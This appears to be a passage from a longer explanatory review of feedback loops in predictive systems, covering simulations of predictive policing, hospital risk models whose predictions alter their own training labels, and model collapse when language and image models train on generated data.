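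Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, which is where the health-based estimate places them. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. She added that the result of the second run doesn't depend on the estimate being right, since extra records will strengthen the forecast for a targeted square wherever drug use really occurs. The study is also limited because it did not involve any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force, as The Markup (2021) notes.

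### Two areas at a time

Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to test their urn model and then the PredPol algorithm. They paired the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, first with the area that had the second most, 379, and then with a randomly chosen area that had 7. These counts set the starting numbers of balls in the urn. They based the true crime rates on estimated drug use, which gave 3.69 incidents a day in the top area, 2.82 in the second and 2.36 in the randomly chosen one.

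The top area should therefore get 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, of the patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second. The police records were a much worse guide in the second pairing, where they gave the top area 99% of the balls at the start.

Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's reliance on recent records. They ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days. When only the officers' own discoveries counted, the top area ended up with 100% of the patrols in both pairings. When the researchers discarded discoveries according to how often officers visited each area, its share of patrols moved to the correct values of 56.7% and 61.0%.

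In the PredPol test, the algorithm trained each day on the previous 180 days of records. The officer then went to one of the two areas at random, with probability proportional to each area's forecast. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share. The corrected forecasts fluctuated around that share but were still quite noisy.

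This correction only filters the records fed into the software, so a police force could apply it even if the software's code is secret. But the force would still need some randomness in its patrols, which Lum and Isaac's rule of always picking the top-ranked squares does not provide.

### An invented European city

*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes simulations of fictitious cities with some settings taken from European data. The first city has two districts and about 200 crimes a month. The crime forecast changes weekly, and each district receives patrols in proportion to its predicted crime.

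In one simulation by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), two districts had equal true crime, but one began with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. FRA first used each district's share of recorded crime as the forecast, and the split never changed. It then switched to naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, and within about 40 weeks one district had all the patrols.

Naive Bayes did the same when the patrols started evenly divided. It sent all of them to district 1 in five runs and to district 2 in the other five, taking from 75 to more than 400 weeks. This is more extreme than the result of the urn model, where equal crime rates leave the split at a random value between the extremes. According to FRA, this happens because machine-learning models can overreact to chance differences in their training data. It found that regularisation, the kind of penalty on extreme predictions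 that Hardt analysed, had some success in preventing this.

FRA also varied crime, reporting and visibility in the two districts:

| Conditions | Where the patrols go |
|---|---|
| True crime differs, and residents report about 10% of crimes or none | They run away to one district, even without machine learning |
| Residents of both districts report crimes at the same rate | The runaway effect weakens |
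| True crime is nearly equal, but one district reports more than twice as large a share of it | The district with less crime can get most of the patrols |
| Nobody reports crimes, and they are easier to see in the district with fewer of them | The district with less crime gets all the patrols |

The second simulation uses an earthquake model like PredPol's in a city of 25 cells. The five cells with the highest forecasts each get five times as many police as an ordinary cell. If those five cells had only a fifth of the city's crime and discoveries rose in proportion to patrols, they would still produce 56% of discovered crimes.

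FRA gave all 25 cells the same true crime rate but gave five of them a history of more recorded crime (50% more according to the main text, 100% more according to the technical annex). After a simulated year, the forecasts had risen in those five cells and fallen in the others, and the pattern persisted through the second year. The model still came to overestimate crime in the top cells when the historical records were accurate, with both the true rates and the old records taken from Berlin's car-theft statistics. Cleaning up past data would therefore not be enough if the patrol rule stayed the same.

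In a 2022 simulation, Chapman and others scattered artificial crimes at random and sent police to the ten regions that the PredPol algorithm ranked highest. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed in a control without the feedback. Semsar, Waters and colleagues describe the simulation in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026). They suspect that limiting police to ten regions may have mattered as much as the algorithm, since the other regions get no police even if their forecasts are the same as those of the chosen ten.

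These are fully automated systems. FRA cautions that in a real police force, people would interpret and question the forecasts before sending anyone out.

### Crimes that victims report

The loops in these simulations depend on crimes that officers discover, but vendors say their products use other data. Akpinar and colleagues recount that PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and that the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said their crime data came from victims. If victims report burglaries to the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, sending more patrols will not create more burglary records.

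PredPol told Mic that it leaves out drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*), which supports part of the critics' case. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also accepts that feedback loops are possible with victimless offences, where officers have more discretion. Officers in that experiment made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues. Similar patrols would therefore add almost nothing to arrest records.

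The two kinds of data are less distinct in practice. HRDAG points out that the Oakland file contained all recorded drug incidents, including reports that led to no arrest. Isaac quotes an email in which PredPol's lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company's predictions covered drug crimes.

Accurate reports weaken the feedback loop in the urn model. With the Oakland figures, and with reports and discoveries counted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the top area 59.9% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7% in one case, and 65.9% instead of 61.0% in another. These errors are between three and five percentage points, compared with about 40 when the urn uses discoveries alone. Ensign and colleagues also found that the PredPol algorithm could still drift even when its data included many reported incidents, and that filtering only the discoveries brought it back to the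 right share.

If the software ignores crimes that patrols discover, the feedback loop in the urn model disappears, and patrols follow residents' reports exactly. The vendors' objection is therefore correct about the loop, as long as patrols do not affect reporting. But patrols may still go to the wrong places if people in some areas are less likely to report a crime than people in others.

Akpinar and colleagues tested this with data from Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people across 19 urban districts. The survey asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The researchers generated artificial crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some to match its reporting rate. They trained an earthquake-style model on the remaining crimes and compared its predicted hot spots with those predicted from the full set.

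The predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with medium or high crime and high reporting. A simple moving average of past crimes had the same problem. Suppose one district has 100 crimes and residents report 20% of them, while another has 60 crimes and residents report 40%. The police receive 20 reports from the first district and 24 from the second, so the safer district ranks higher.

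This simulation has no patrols or feedback. The error is present from the first forecast and lasts as long as reporting rates differ. It is also hard to predict whom the error will harm. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, 44%, so one cannot assume that reporting is always lowest in Black neighbourhoods. Correcting for reporting rates requires local surveys, but the US government publishes its survey results only nationally and for urban, suburban and rural areas as groups.

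*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares the crime records of similar areas to look for possible reporting gaps without a survey. An area whose records differ from those of similar areas may deserve a closer look, but according to the paper, the difference does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

Victims' reports can also form a feedback loop if policing affects people's willingness to call. Isaac cites a 1998 study by Levitt of 26 large American cities, in which having 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% higher reporting rate for household thefts. If this relation also held between neighbourhoods, and the police assigned patrols in proportion to reports, two areas with crime in a ratio of 2 to 1 would end up with patrols in a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The loop would therefore stabilise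 after a small distortion. Policing can also make people less willing to call. Isaac cites an estimate that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

### Baltimore with both kinds of record

Semsar and colleagues combined reports and discoveries in a simulation of Baltimore, where police began using predictive models around 2018. They treated the city's crime database as a complete list of the crimes that occurred and simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019. They compared the PredPol algorithm with two traditional hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. One map used the latest month of records and the other at least a year.

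The simulations tested each method in eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and discoveries alone or discoveries plus reports. In the settings with reports, every crime had a 40% chance of being reported. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and three would detect 87.5%. Each extra officer therefore adds fewer detected crimes to the records than the one before, which should make the loop weaker than in the urn model, where discoveries rise in proportion to visits.

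PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It also generally spread officers more evenly across neighbourhoods than the maps did. But this advantage shrank over time, as PredPol's patrols became less evenly matched to neighbourhood crime in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. On the last day, the longer map detected the most crime in six settings. A trial of a few weeks could therefore favour a method that does worse over a year.

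The racial pattern differed from Oakland's. PredPol's patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods over time in most settings when all crimes were included, but mainly towards Black neighbourhoods when only aggravated assaults were. The drift was also less steady than in the urn model, because real crime moved around the city during the year and new reports sometimes drew officers away from the areas they had been patrolling most.

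Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform 40% reporting rate is unrealistic, and the Bogotá results suggest that this assumption could matter a great deal. They also left out deterrence, as did the Oakland and FRA simulations. In all these simulations, patrols can record crimes but not prevent them, so the forecasts cannot become self-defeating.

*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, includes deterrence but does not study a forecasting tool. In the model, hot-spot patrols reduce crime where they go, but some of that crime reappears in places with fewer police. Reporting rises with trust in institutions, so the model counts crimes and reports separately. A forecasting tool trained only on the reports could treat an increase in trust as an increase in crime.

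## Simulations with hospital records

A hospital prediction can be self-fulfilling, if doctors stop treating a patient because a model wrongly predicts death, or self-defeating, if a correct warning leads to treatment that saves the patient. Researchers have simulated both cases with real intensive-care records. They changed some of the recorded outcomes to reflect how a model's use might have affected them, then retrained on the altered records.

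### Errors that become labels

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeatedly retraining a model that predicts death in intensive care. It used records of 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, in which about 10% of patients died. The first version of the model was trained on records from 1996 and 1997, and later versions on newer records as each year passed. When the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, the simulation could change that patient's label to a death, as if clinicians had believed the prediction and switched to palliative care, which eases symptoms without treating the disease. The simulation did not change the labels of patients who had died when the model predicted survival, because they would have died even if clinicians had believed the prediction and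 continued treatment.

Adam and colleagues started with a model whose false positive rate, the share of survivors it wrongly flags, was 20%. Among 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, the model would flag 180 of the 900 survivors. If clinicians always followed it, the records would show 280 deaths and only 720 survivors. After each retraining, the researchers reset the cutoff so that the model would again flag 20% of the survivors in its data. If the retrained model has learned to flag the original 180, it can flag another 144 and still appear to meet the 20% target, although its true false positive rate would be 36%, rising to 49% after one more round.

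This arithmetic uses only the latest records. Many of the simulated models also kept older ones, which slows the process, but the false positive rate still rose with the number of updates when clinicians followed every prediction. Keeping the original cutoff made the increase worse.

The usual measure of a medical model's performance does not always show this. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In a test with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the AUC stayed about the same while the false positive rate rose, because retraining moved the cutoff but left patients in roughly the same order. The AUC of a more complex type of model fell. With feedback, the version that Adam and colleagues updated every year did worse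 than one they never updated, although updating helped when there was no feedback.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe an end state in which the model predicts its own outputs instead of the outcomes doctors care about. In the extreme case, the model flags every patient, clinicians withdraw treatment from all of them, and they all die. The model then makes no errors, so retraining leaves it unchanged, like the transplant model whose survival estimate fell to 0%. Long before then, a hospital that checked predictions against its own records could see steady or improving performance. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model without showing anyone its output, cannot reveal the problem either, because nobody acts on the predictions.

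Developers' choices partly determine how quickly a model deteriorates. In the 2022 simulations, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because it could fit the false labels more closely. When the rate was 10%, the size of the model made no clear difference. The cutoff with the best F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A more cautious cutoff, which wrongly flagged 9%, gave better results in the long run.

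Discarding old records also made the models perform worse. In the 2020 paper, retraining on only the past year of records was one of the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it because it adapts fastest to outside drift. In the 2022 paper, frequent updates were no worse than rare ones if the training data included all the old records, but they were clearly worse if it included only a sliding window of recent records.

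The 2022 simulations assume the worst case, in which clinicians follow every prediction and every false prediction of death comes true. The 2020 paper also simulated clinicians who followed only between 50% and 90% of predictions, which slowed the deterioration considerably.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Adam and colleagues leave out cases where a correct prediction averts the outcome, because they consider these a different problem that needs different methods. This problem occurred in the earlier example of follow-up calls, where retraining lowered the patients' score from 40% to 24%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* explains in causal terms why this happens.

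Before any score exists, analysts record patients' characteristics, X, and whether each patient later has the outcome, Y. They fit a first score, ρ0, which estimates the risk of Y given X under ordinary care. The hospital then shows ρ0 to doctors, who act on it. X now affects Y both through the patient's illness and through the doctors' response to the score.

When analysts fit a second score, ρ1, they use X as it was before the doctors acted and Y as it was afterwards. The new score therefore estimates

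the probability of Y, given X and given that doctors have seen ρ0

The estimate ρ1 may be perfectly accurate while doctors see ρ0, but they stop seeing ρ0 when the hospital replaces it with ρ1.

One of the paper's examples is a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. Suppose 1,000 patients take it, and their risk is 30% on the drug and 10% off it. Doctors see the high scores and take 900 of them off the drug. On average, 90 of those patients and 30 of the other 100 go into hospital. The analysts' file lists all 1,000 as taking the drug, because that was true when the hospital calculated the score. The new model therefore estimates a 12% risk for people on the drug, barely higher than everyone else's. If doctors trust this score and leave the next 1,000 patients on the drug, about 300 of them will go into hospital.

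The developers of Scotland's admission score acknowledge the same risk in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

If the hospital keeps replacing scores this way, each score is a function of the previous one, as in Hardt's recursion with negative feedback, although the function need not be a straight line. Liley and colleagues prove that it has exactly one stable point. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores eventually alternate between two values, unless they started at the stable point. If doctors respond weakly enough, the scores converge.

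A hospital can help only a limited number of patients and wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible. Liley and colleagues give an example in which the score converges but does not achieve this. They also show that a better method of fitting the score can perform worse once doctors act on the score, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

The argument makes the simplifying assumptions that each round has new patients, doctors always respond to a given score in the same way, and analysts use only the latest records. It does not depend on poor modelling, because each score in the repeated-updating analysis fits its data perfectly.

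One remedy Liley and colleagues discuss is to keep the old score and use it alongside the new one. Doctors first act on the old score, ρ0, and then use the new one, ρ1, to decide who needs further help. The new score is then accurate because it estimates the risk that remains after doctors have responded to the old one. But each update adds another round of interventions, with no limit on the total cost. Analysts could instead retrain on a holdout set, or model the doctors' actions explicitly, which requires measuring patients more often.

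### Retraining on altered intensive-care records

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions to test the effect of successful warnings. The records came from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the Boston hospital whose data Adam and colleagues used.

For the retraining test, the researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model to predict death using records from one period, then simulated its use in the next. For a set share of its correct warnings, they changed the recorded death to survival, as if doctors had acted in time. They then retrained the model, tested it and moved on to the next period, leaving the altered labels in place. They tried shares of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, and compared each with a baseline in which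 the model had no effect on patients.

Each new version had a cutoff that gave it 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flagged 90% of the patients who died. Its specificity is the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. In the main results, from the Boston data, the 5% share had these effects after one retraining:

| Measure | Baseline | 5% of correct warnings prevent a death |
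|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |

At the lower specificity, 73 of every 100 survivors would set off a false alarm, compared with 56 at baseline. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the causal argument.

These figures come from a preprint. The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports in its abstract that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The preprint's fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a loss of 39%, the top of that range. The abstract gives no AUC figures. If both versions use the same simulation runs, a higher share of prevented deaths did not make the first retraining more harmful, which would be odd if prevented deaths were the main cause of the loss.

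### How much of the loss comes from neglect

The researchers also changed some labels in the opposite direction, from survival to death. They assumed that staff who relied on the model would neglect some of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive, so they relabeled 1% of those patients as deaths, regardless of the share of warnings that succeeded.

Neglecting 1% of the patients the model correctly clears changes about as many labels as preventing 5% of the deaths it correctly warns of, because it clears many more patients than it warns about. In 1,000 admissions with 100 deaths, about the rate in the data that Adam and colleagues used, the model correctly warns of 90 deaths, and preventing 5% of them changes four or five labels. With a specificity of 0.44, it correctly clears 396 survivors, and neglecting 1% of them changes about four. If the death rate is well below 10%, neglect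 changes more labels than prevention.

Neglect also has a much larger effect on specificity. The deaths it adds are among patients with low scores, so to reach 90% sensitivity again, the analysts have to lower the cutoff a long way and flag many survivors in the process. Suppose that the order of the patients' scores stays the same and that deaths below the old cutoff are spread evenly. These rough calculations then give:

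| Labels changed | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Prevented deaths only | 0.42 |
| Neglect only | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.31 |

In reality, the deaths that the model missed probably cluster just below the cutoff. That would make all the falls smaller, but neglect would still cause most of the total. The calculation also assumes that the baseline is free of neglect, because Vaid and colleagues describe it as laboratory conditions. Under the same assumptions, the AUC would drop only to about 0.79, so the rest of the fall to 0.74 probably comes from what the model learned from the altered labels.

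The results for larger shares also suggest that neglect matters. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 at baseline, 0.48 when 5% of warnings succeeded and 0.41 when 50% did. Ten times as many prevented deaths increased the loss of specificity by only about 60%. A fixed amount of neglect would produce this pattern, but so would prevented deaths alone if their effect levels off as their number grows.

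Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect. That may well be true, but all the retraining results in the preprint's main text include neglect, so the headline figures are weak evidence that a few successful warnings are enough to ruin a model.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, partly replicate this effect without simulating neglect. They took a published hospital model and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged, some of whom then avoided the outcome. The model's AUC fell substantially as treatment became almost universal and almost always effective. Because they never retrained the model, its real ability to predict had not changed, and the whole decline came from checking it against outcomes it had helped to prevent. This confirms that successful warnings alone can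 make a model look worse, but it does not test Vaid and colleagues' finding that retraining on those outcomes then makes the model worse.

Retraining can still be useful when a model does not affect its own data. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a 2026 study of emergency patients, retraining every six months raised the average AUC over 2018–2023 from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every three months gave no further improvement.

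### Damage to other models

A successful warning can also affect the data for a model that predicts something else. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can lead to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent the injury also helps them prevent some deaths. If the hospital later builds its first mortality model, it will train that model on data that include patients who had all the warning signs but survived.

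Vaid and colleagues simulated this with the Mount Sinai records. The training data for the mortality model contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of which followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When 5% of correct kidney warnings succeeded, the simulation changed 18 of these deaths to survivals, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When 50% succeeded, it changed 185 deaths, and specificity fell to 0.54. The AUC fell much less, from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. The journal abstract reports a specificity loss of 8% to 15%, which agrees with the preprint.

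Neglect plays a much smaller part here, because the first model caught 90% of kidney injuries and neglect affected only 1% of the patients whose injuries it missed. The loss of about 8% at the lowest share is therefore better evidence for the effect of prevented outcomes than the 39% loss in the retraining test. This kind of loss is also more awkward for hospitals, because the team building the mortality model may not know that the kidney model influenced their data.

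In another test, the kidney and mortality models ran side by side. If a doctor acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed, and the simulation counted the other model's prediction as invalid. This invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions when doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, and 5,841 when they acted on 75%. The researchers recommend calculating new predictions after every change in treatment. But their accuracy measure treats every invalid prediction as a failure, even if it would have proved correct.

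### What the fixes achieve

Vaid and colleagues tried to repair the training data in two ways. They either added an input showing whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, or removed the patients whose doctors had done so. In the retraining test, these fixes mostly restored the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that focuses on how well a model finds the patients who die, but they did not restore specificity. In the kidney test, the fixes helped to varying degrees when few warnings succeeded and made no noticeable difference when many did.

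Each fix has a weakness. When an input was added, the model tended to rely on it too heavily and then did worse on new patients. Removing patients leaves fewer deaths to learn from. It also requires a record of which predictions doctors acted on. Without one, the hospital might have to remove every patient the model flagged. In the example of 1,000 admissions, that would be 594 patients, including 90 of the 100 who died.

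Many hospitals may lack such a record. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that routine data may not show whether anyone used a model for a particular patient, and that even a record of its use does not show how the clinician responded. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the journal version recommends tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, and simulating the updating plan at each hospital before a model goes into use.

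Removing every flagged patient worked better against accepted errors, and in the 2020 simulations by Adam and colleagues it came closest to an ideal correction in which the false labels were known. Removing only the flagged patients with the least confident predictions did worse than removing recorded deaths at random. More complex methods for finding the false labels also performed poorly in the 2022 paper, and on a set of credit records they did no better than chance.

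*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that a prediction has influenced, instead of removing them. This would keep more of the data, but the hospital would still need to know which outcomes had been influenced.

### Accurate models that do harm

A model can harm patients the first time a hospital uses it, before any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment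 from the patients who benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours but doubles it with fast-growing ones:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

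Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC could increase by more than 0.1 in harmful cases, even without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

A rising AUC can also be a good sign. Under the paper's assumptions, its meaning depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

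| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Follow-up calls to high-risk patients who previously got no calls are an example of the last row. If the calls work, these patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the model's AUC falls. A hospital that treated the lower AUC as a fault might withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

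Calibration is a different check that compares the predicted risk with how often the outcome happens. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of these patients now survive, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the change made no difference to the outcome. Staying well calibrated is therefore a bad sign for a model meant to improve treatment decisions.

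Retraining would remove this clue, as in the transplant example. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and have a higher AUC than the original had before deployment, while the extra deaths continued.

The proofs cover a simple case with two kinds of patient in fixed proportions and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If treatment already varied between patients, or if the mix of patients changed, the table would no longer be reliable. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues say that the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

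## Experiments in which models train on generated text

In the hospital simulations, a prediction changed what happened to a patient, and the outcome became a training label. A generative model, which produces text or images, can affect future training data without changing anyone's outcome. If a hospital uses one to draft discharge summaries and later trains a new model on its records, the new model learns from text the old one wrote. This can damage the new model. Researchers call the damage "model collapse", though they disagree about how severe it must be for the term to apply.

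### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose one of 1,000 radiology reports mentions a rare tumour. A model learns from the reports perfectly, so each report it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the tumour. It writes 1,000 new reports, and the next model trains on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the tumour is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happened, the next model would have no example of the tumour, so neither it nor any model trained on its output would ever write about it.

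If the tumour survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next one. The chance that it has disappeared by the fifth generation is about 73%. For a finding that began in 10 reports the chance is about 4%, and for one that began in 100 it is practically zero. Rare cases vanish first because a small count can easily reach zero by chance and then stays there, even though the model in this example has no tendency to ignore them.

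Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of this problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. If the process in the example continued forever, the model would eventually produce only one kind of report. The chance that a given kind survived would equal its share of the original data.

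Refitting can also add errors that a larger sample would not remove. A model may be too simple for its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two separate clusters, or the training method may favour certain patterns. The next model then learns these errors.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. For each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), the model generated the next 64, which produced a dataset as large as the original. Each new model then trained on the previous model's output. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. On real text, the first model's perplexity was 34, and later models trained without any real data scored 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, a prompt about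 medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly. However, these models made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

### Keeping the old data

Few organisations delete all their old records whenever they build a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data in each round with adding generated data to what was already there. They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If the first model has an average squared error of E, the error of the nth model is

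data replaced: n × E

data accumulated: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10E with replacement and 1.55E with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.65E, however many rounds follow, because the batch from round n makes up only 1/n of the pool and its noise adds only E/n² to the squared error. The police urn with equal crime rates stabilizes for a similar reason. In both cases, early errors stay in the data, but later rounds add very little to them.

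Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose from round to round when newly generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried purely generated datasets as large as the accumulated ones. Error still rose, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here means text from outside the loop.

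Models that generated molecules gave similar results, but the error of models that generated faces rose slowly even when data accumulated. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer had details such as glasses.

Whether the face models collapsed depends on the definition. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, a model collapses only if its error grows without limit, whereas Shumailov and colleagues also count the loss of rare cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as having a much larger error than a model trained on the same amount of real data. By that definition, even the accumulating regression collapses. After ten rounds, its pool is ten times the original size and its error has risen to 1.55E, whereas training on that much real data would have cut the error to roughly 0.1E.

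### How much real data is enough

Researchers agree more about the extremes. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data, and a high enough share of real data keeps them stable.

Findings about mixtures of human and generated data still conflict. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites work in which a small proportion of generated data did serious harm, and other work in which collapse was avoidable or the generated data helped. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier research implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

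Hardt reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that real text stays stable as the model retrains. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of real text by the generated share of the training data. If 80% of the data is generated and 20% is fresh real text, each round shrinks the gap to 0.8 of its previous size, and less than a tenth of the original gap remains after 11 rounds.

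The share of real data can shrink towards zero, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. The gap eventually closes with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which meet this condition, but half of it remains with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which do not.

Keeping all the old data greatly slows this recovery. Suppose each round adds one part real text to four parts generated text, and the original pool is as large as one round's additions. Reducing the gap to a tenth then takes more than 100,000 rounds, compared with 11 if old data is discarded. This is consistent with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose first model learns from real data and so has no such gap to close. Their method only has to limit the noise that later rounds add. An agency whose files are already full of generated text does have a gap to close, so keeping everything may be a poor policy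 for it.

Hardt's result assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for rare cases disappearing by chance, as the rare tumour did. It also requires real text for every relevant kind of case. If clinicians write 20% of a hospital's notes but one specialist clinic uses the model to generate all of its notes, the notes clinicians write elsewhere may do nothing to correct the model's errors about that clinic's patients.

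Counting rare cases does not always reveal their loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories, with noise added to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the typical bags and made some other items look enough like bags to keep the total up.

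### When bias grows from round to round

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied datasets to which both people and a model add labels. In their example, every picture shows a woman who works in health care, with no sign of whether she is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse".

The most accurate policy is to label every new picture "nurse", which is right 67% of the time. If the model labels as many new pictures as the dataset already holds and these are added to it, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels pictures "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but is right only 56% of the time. An agency that chooses its model by accuracy alone would pick the one that makes the dataset more biased.

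Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far bias can grow. Suppose that, on some measure of bias, a model's outputs differ from its training data by at most δ on average, and that this difference does not increase as the dataset grows. If people label m new items per round and the model labels k, the total increase in bias is at most

δ × (m + k) / m

This limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new items and 5δ if it labels 80% of them. When the model's outputs resemble random samples from the training data, δ is small, so bias stays nearly constant. The limit does not show whether the original level of bias was acceptable.

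In one test, half of the images in a dataset showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

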